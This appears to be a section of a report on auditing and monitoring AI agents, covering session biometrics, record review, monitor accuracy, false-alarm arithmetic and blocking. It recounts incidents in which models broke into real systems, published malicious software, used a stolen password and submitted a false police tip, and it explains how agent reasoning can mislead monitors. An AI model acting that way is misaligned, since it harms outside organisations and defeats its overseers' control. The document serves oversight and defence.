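Some PAM products base their risk scores partly on how each administrator types. One Identity's *Safeguard for Privileged Analytics Configuration Guide* (2025) describes software that measures how long a user takes to press combinations of keys and builds a typing profile from at least five sessions of about 200 keystrokes each. A separate profile, which the company labels experimental, covers mouse movements. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password, their typing should differ from the administrator's profile.

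This signal fails for agents because the harness sets their typing rhythm. Fifty copies of the same agent may type identically, and an attacker who steals an agent's credentials could run the same software. An agent's typing also stays the same when it follows a prompt injection. Agents may also type too little to build a profile. In one of the tasks in *Whose Agent Are You?*, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pressed only about 40 to 70 keys.

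The problem is worse when an agent shares an employee's login. One Identity's software keeps adjusting each user's profile, so the agent's sessions could gradually become part of the employee's "normal" behaviour. To reduce errors, the software also discards the highest and lowest scores that its algorithms give a session. If an agent uses a clerk's login at her usual hours and on her usual server, its typing may be the only thing that looks odd, and the software would discard that score unless the customer had marked the typing algorithm as trusted.

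The same product can tag a session as "scripted" based on the timing of sessions, not on typing. One test detects sessions that repeatedly start at the same minute of the hour, such as 8:30, 10:30 and 11:30. The other flags the fifth in a run of sessions separated by equal gaps. An agent on a fixed timetable would probably get the tag, but one that the clerk starts whenever invoices arrive probably would not. The second test also ignores gaps shorter than ten minutes, so it could miss an agent that works through one short session after another.

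Other signals that One Identity already collects would be more useful for agents:

| Signal | How well it suits an agent |
|---|---|
| Typing and mouse movement | Poorly, since copies behave alike |
| Login time | Poorly if the agent works at all hours, better if it has a timetable |
| Servers used | Well, since an invoice agent rarely needs the mail server |
| Commands and window titles | Well, though a new model version may change them, and the software does not analyse titles by default |
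| Usual combinations, such as RDP from one address at night | Well, since they may reveal a stolen credential in use elsewhere |

An agent's task is also usually written down, which is rarely true of an administrator's, so auditors can use it as a baseline. Teleport advertises software that compares an agent's actions with its declared objective. A request to enter 60 invoices gives no reason to edit a bank account, so this comparison could catch such an edit even if the agent had made one every week. It would help less with a request to "sort out the supplier accounts", which permits almost any action.

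The harness could also compare runs of the same task. If 51 invoices needed the same four screens and the next one needed a fifth, a reviewer should look at that run. Some agents would trigger many false alarms, however, because their behavior varies between runs. *Whose Agent Are You?* reports that Browser Use varied a lot from session to session.

### Pace and number

A supervisor can watch an administrator live because the administrator works at human speed and eventually stops. Fifty agents running day and night would produce 1,200 hours of sessions a day, 50% more than the 100 IT staff in the earlier storage example. Single sessions can also be very long. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the longest would take a supervisor more than four eight-hour shifts to watch.

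Watching each agent separately may also miss harm that several agents cause together. Teleport warns that agents can each take steps that look harmless but combine to give access to sensitive data. For example, one agent might export customers' names and another their account numbers to the same shared folder. A reviewer would have to compare the agents' sessions to notice.

However, a harness can stop an agent between any two actions, which a supervisor cannot do with a human administrator. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes software that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An organisation can therefore use software to monitor every step and call a person only when something looks wrong.

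Asking a person to approve every step would not work. The Mythos 5 session contained about 1,880 actions, and at 30 seconds each, approvals would take nearly 16 hours. If a person approves only some steps, the choice of steps matters. According to Anthropic's timeline, the model had settled on its plan by action 69 and, at about action 1,400, published the package that outsiders installed. That left plenty of time to intervene, but the steps in between were largely attempts to get an email address and a phone number. A rule that paused the agent only at "publish" would have acted in time, but very late.

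### Explanation

An investigator can ask the administrator why she forwarded the director's mail. She may lie, and even honest people can't reliably report their own motives. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work, in which healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices that were not the real ones. But the administrator remembers the day, and her colleagues may confirm parts of her story. A model has no memory of a session except what the harness saved and gives back to it.

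Models can be good at reporting what they did when asked. In the first of his main studies, Ghosh asked for a final report after each task, and in all 55 cases of cheating the model named the cheat in its report. Without that request, Sonnet and the larger model Opus did not mention the cheat in any of 52 cases. Asking takes almost no effort, so a harness should request a report at the end of every task. However, Ghosh's request invited openness by asking for "anything they should know", and the cheats were simple.

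An agent's stated reasoning is a less reliable guide to its actions than its stated decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) tested agents at poker, where a program can calculate a sensible move for comparison. When the agents stated their decision on a separate line, they acted differently only 0.7% to 1.8% of the time. But in about a third of the mistakes that Wang could classify for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model stated the right rule and reasonable numbers, then announced a decision that contradicted them. Nearly all of these errors were too cautious.

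This suggests that an agent's last statement before a click is a good guide to what it will click, but less reliable about why. Wang also shows how a search tool could mislead an auditor. When he used software to extract the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch rose to between 22% and 26%, mostly because the reasoning mentioned options that the model then rejected. A harness can avoid this by making the model state its decision in a separate field.

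*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes GUI agents that state one intention and then carry out a contradictory action, or that click a button without checking whether something is covering it.

Stated reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor, though still readable. According to Davies and Bearman, none of the three leading developers publishes a full set of tests of whether written reasoning matches the computation behind it.

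Anthropic first reported that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as they often stated in their reasoning. It later regretted judging the model's beliefs only by its own statements. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the session one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the session, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

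Questioning the model did not settle the matter either, because its answers changed with the wording of the question. Its answers included an admission of possible harm 27% of the time when investigators described the question as private, and 13% of the time otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases.

The investigators learned more by rerunning the session. When they edited the record at one point to make it clearer that the target was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before, so its stated belief did not seem to drive its actions. Only an outright statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

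An investigator can rerun an agent's session with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human administrator. This advantage has limits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input, so an investigator needs many reruns. A simulated website used for the reruns may also behave differently from the original. Anthropic says that in practice it still trusts the model's reasoning and answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

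Some evidence also favours explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) had other models predict what a model would do, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. For the best models, the explanation corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But a persuasive explanation is not necessarily a better one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging authors' ages, and the model that explained its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. An investigator should treat an agent's explanation as a lead and test it with reruns and other records.

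### Privacy

Recording people has drawbacks that recording software does not. Ethical Systems cites a study in which job candidates thought less of a company with heavy monitoring and were less likely to accept an offer, even after hearing the usual justifications. Monitoring may also increase staff turnover. These drawbacks are one reason to record only the privileged session instead of the employee's whole desktop, or to wait for grounds for suspicion before recording.

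An agent on its own desktop has no private messages to protect and will not resign. Its operator can reasonably record the whole screen and every movement continuously, although staff would resent such webcam-style surveillance. The only Canadian reasons for restricting session audits that would still apply are the load on the system and the privacy of other people.

An agent that processes patient records or invoices still displays the same personal details on screen as an employee would, and it may process many more records overnight. If the operator uses One Identity's full indexing, the searchable archive of the agent's work could become a second copy of the customer database that different people are allowed to read. The operator needs the same masking, access limits and deletion dates as for recordings of staff.

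Recordings of an agent can also capture information about the employee who uses it. Teleport's product captures the prompts and messages people send to agents. A clerk's prompts may show when she works, which tasks she finds difficult and what she thinks of a supplier. If the agent works in her own mailbox, the screenshots may include a message from her doctor. An employer that would not record her whole desktop should not do so indirectly through her agent. The employer can give the agent a separate desktop and mailbox, and let only people investigating a particular action read her prompts.

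## How well does reviewing agent records detect misconduct?

Reviewers have used agent records to reconstruct serious misconduct in detail. But in several well-documented cases from 2026, they did so months after the event, and nobody had read the records until then.

### Break-ins that went unnoticed for months

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

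One of the three was the Mythos 5 run that published malicious software on PyPI. In another, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The search took about a day, so the three-month delay was mainly because no one had looked sooner. None of the models tried to conceal its actions. Before these incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so a random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one.

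Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI responded fastest. Its security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, before Anthropic knew about it.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, and the search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that had agreed to investigate. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The search missed this incident because it left out the relevant records, which can also happen with One Identity's central search.

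Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from many other tests, training environments and subordinate agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript, for 120 hours a month, would have needed over 100 years.

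Finding four incidents that the company already knew about is only a modest test of the search, because it does not show how many unknown incidents the search missed. A search for break-ins may also miss other kinds of misconduct.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress called the company's account of the first three incidents troubling. They pointed to the three-month delay and to the review starting two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

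### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a group of less severe cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. On 18 July, the company asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending information to the police.

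According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, but Anthropic says it was 8 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), officers then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Both organisations had held a record of it since July. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

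Even a reviewer who checked the record promptly might have missed this tip. Claude was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so a program that checked actions against that list might have found no violation. The tip is also worded like an ordinary one. To recognise it as false, a reviewer would have to know that software wrote it, or compare it with the page and notice that the page had no matching description.

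The four break-ins had a similar problem because none of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, so a reviewer had no written limit to check its actions against. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and to give the same limits to the monitoring software.

### What automated reviewers catch

Vendors of AI summaries for human sessions publish little about their accuracy. There is somewhat more evidence for software that reviews agents. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents:

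| Monitor | When it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors for internal tests | Before an action runs | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5 | While the model is in use | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code | Before an action runs | Would have blocked two of the three |
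| New monitors that read the model's reasoning | After the run | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor. The last monitor in the table missed the incident that worried Anthropic most because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. An operator could add a second monitor that receives only the actions and their results.

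Three incidents are too few to establish a detection rate, and the company already knew what had happened in each. A test on only harmful runs also cannot show how often a monitor would stop harmless work.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a survey of research papers, gives a broader measure from 2025. It describes a method in which weaker AI models use summaries of stronger agents' work to look for sabotage. The method improved detection, but the monitors still reached an AUROC of only 0.87 on complex scenarios. This means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one harmful and one harmless run, the monitor would give the harmful run the higher suspicion score 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

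An AUROC does not fix the detection rate, because the operator still has to choose the score that triggers an alert. If the scores for harmful and harmless runs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.87 would give roughly these choices:

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Harmful runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2% | 32% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 38% | 90% |

Real scores may not follow those curves, and monitors built on newer models may do better. But 0.87 sounds better than the performance it implies when an organisation can tolerate few false alarms.

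Simpler programs can check fixed rules, such as whether an approval came before a payment. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent logs through such software. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action. The study also tested a simple check on where content had come from. One planted line of text defeated this check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this weakness by matching each result to a request the agent had actually made.

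A reviewer also needs to examine the agent's actions, not only the finished work. Shah and Kathrotia cite APEX-Harm, a set of workplace tasks on which agents often took an unauthorised action while producing a correct result. A manager who opened only the completed spreadsheet would approve such a run.

These findings do not settle whether screenshots help an automated reviewer. Screenshots should help when the text log is ambiguous, such as when it records only the coordinates of a click. But they take more computing power to process and may contain text written by an attacker. An organisation could test whether they help by planting misconduct in otherwise ordinary runs and having the same model judge those runs with and without screenshots. It would need around 200 planted runs for each condition to distinguish reliably between detection rates of 80% and 90%, as well as harmless runs to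 measure false alarms.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once a monitor flags a run, an investigator still has to find the cause, possibly among more than a thousand actions. Early attempts to automate this search did badly. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the first three methods tried on Who&When, a collection of failure logs from groups of agents working together, identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. AI models that can read very long texts also performed poorly on TRAIL, a set of agent traces in which people had marked the errors.

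More detailed records should help. In Shah and Kathrotia's 240 test runs, full harness records led to the faulty step far more often than an ordinary trace did. The choice of faults favoured their design, but the result suggests that improving the record can help at least as much as improving the reviewer.

Sometimes no single step is clearly responsible for the misconduct. In the January incident that Anthropic described, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to stop, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried to stop seven more times. Later it found an outside organisation's machine, took a password from a file there and used it to gain administrator access.

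An investigator could reasonably blame the address mistake, the harness's failure to let the model stop, or the decision to use the password, and each has a different remedy. A benchmark that accepts only one of these answers would mark the other two wrong, although all three could be useful.

Only about 1% of the model's reasoning passages raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated organisation, and all of them came from one part of the run. At action 904, for example, it reasoned that the machines were probably not part of its exercise, but by action 1,271 it had concluded that they probably were. A reviewer who read only the end of the transcript would have found an agent that seemed sure it had permission.

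The cause of a harmful action may also lie in an earlier session. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the attacker's instructions to its memory, and later recalled them on other websites. A recording of the later session would show the harmful action but not the page that led to it, so the investigator would need a link from the saved memory to its source.

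Reruns like those of the Mythos 5 session can narrow down the cause. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from a point in its attack, the model continued to engage with the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real lowered this only to 67%. Adding a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read information. An explicit prohibition in the user's message lowered it to zero. The model had already recognised that the company was real, so telling it plainly what it was not authorised to do was more useful.

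Reruns can also correct an overly favourable impression of a model. The internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When the company later reran the model from that point, it backed away only about 5.5% of the time. The original transcript was accurate but recorded an unusually good outcome, so a reviewer who relied on it alone would have badly misjudged how the model usually behaved.

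### Why most alerts are false

Harmful sessions are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation's agents complete 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

- The monitor detects 9 of the 10 harmful sessions.
- It also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless sessions, which is about 200.
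- The reviewers receive about 209 alerts, of which 9 are true, or roughly one in 23.

Under the same bell-curve assumption, this monitor would have an AUROC of about 0.99, which is much better than the other monitor's 0.87. The table shows what would happen if the organisation improved the monitor or had fewer harmful sessions.

| Harmful sessions in 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
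|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 10 | 99% | 2% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 1 | 200 | 0.4% |

Raising the detection rate to 99% would find about one more harmful session but would hardly reduce the reviewers' work. Cutting false alarms to 0.2% would leave them with only 29 alerts.

The last row may be closer to ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). A session can contain hundreds of responses, so the rate per session could be higher. The figure also omits anything the monitoring missed.

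In risky tests, true alerts can far outnumber false ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. At the same 90% and 2% rates, a monitor would raise about eight true alerts and probably no more than one false one. A company that judged its monitor by such a test would be unprepared for the number of false alarms in everyday work.

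The monitor is still useful despite its false alarms. Reviewing all 209 alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 52 hours, or nearly nine days at six hours a day. A random sample of 209 sessions would contain on average only 0.2 harmful ones, so reviewing the alerts would find about 43 times as many.

Keeping reviewers attentive is difficult when 22 of every 23 alerts are false. People searching luggage missed more targets as the targets became rarer, and session reviewers might do the same. If they wrongly dismissed a fifth of the true alerts, the organisation would catch seven harmful sessions instead of nine.

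Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and people checked each flag. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company has since tightened the conditions for dismissing a flag. An organisation that reviews agent sessions could likewise require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a sample of dismissals.

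A second automated check can also reduce the number of alerts people have to review, as in the search of 481 million transcripts. If the second check kept 90% of the true alerts and removed 90% of the false ones, people would receive about 28 alerts, eight of them true. The two checks should use different information where possible, because they may make the same mistake if both rely on the same misleading text.

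### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

Review after the fact cannot undo harm, and some harm happens quickly. Fifteen systems installed the PyPI package during the hour it was available. A perfect review that evening would have let Anthropic warn the systems' owners sooner, but would not have prevented the installations. In one run, Opus 4.7 called a function for deleting accounts and probably deleted a real user's record.

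Other actions leave more time. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details in the afternoon and the company doesn't pay its suppliers until Friday, a review that night could still prevent the loss. A company can therefore decide which actions to block based on how soon they would cause irreversible harm.

The case for blocking has grown stronger since the summer. Anthropic already blocks attempted escapes from its test environments. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has since built tooling that, in tests, blocked all the cases it disclosed in October, including the police tip. Anthropic still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. Without a connection, a model cannot reach an outside website even if the monitor makes a mistake.

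Blocking has its own problem with false alarms because the monitor has to judge every action. Suppose it wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A session of 1,880 actions, about the length of the Mythos 5 run, would have an 85% chance of at least one unnecessary interruption. To keep that chance down to 2%, the monitor could wrongly stop only about one harmless action in 93,000. Organisations can reduce interruptions by checking only the actions they class as risky, but any harmful action they haven't classed that way will then go through.

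A blocking monitor must also allow or block an action before later ones happen, so it may miss harm that several agents cause together. A reviewer working afterwards can compare the agents' sessions, take as long as necessary and use evidence that did not exist at the time, such as a complaint from a supplier. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewer's time but does not interrupt anyone's work.

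Stored records also let an organisation search past activity when it learns about a new kind of misconduct. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search old transcripts for break-ins, and Anthropic could then test its blocking monitors on the incidents it found. A list of blocked actions would not have included these incidents, because nothing had blocked them.

Blocking misconduct during training may also teach a model to avoid the monitor and continue the behaviour in another form, because the model loses rewards whenever it is caught. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid encouraging this. An operator who trains an agent on its own work would need to take similar care, and should keep reviewing sessions in which the blocking monitor found nothing.
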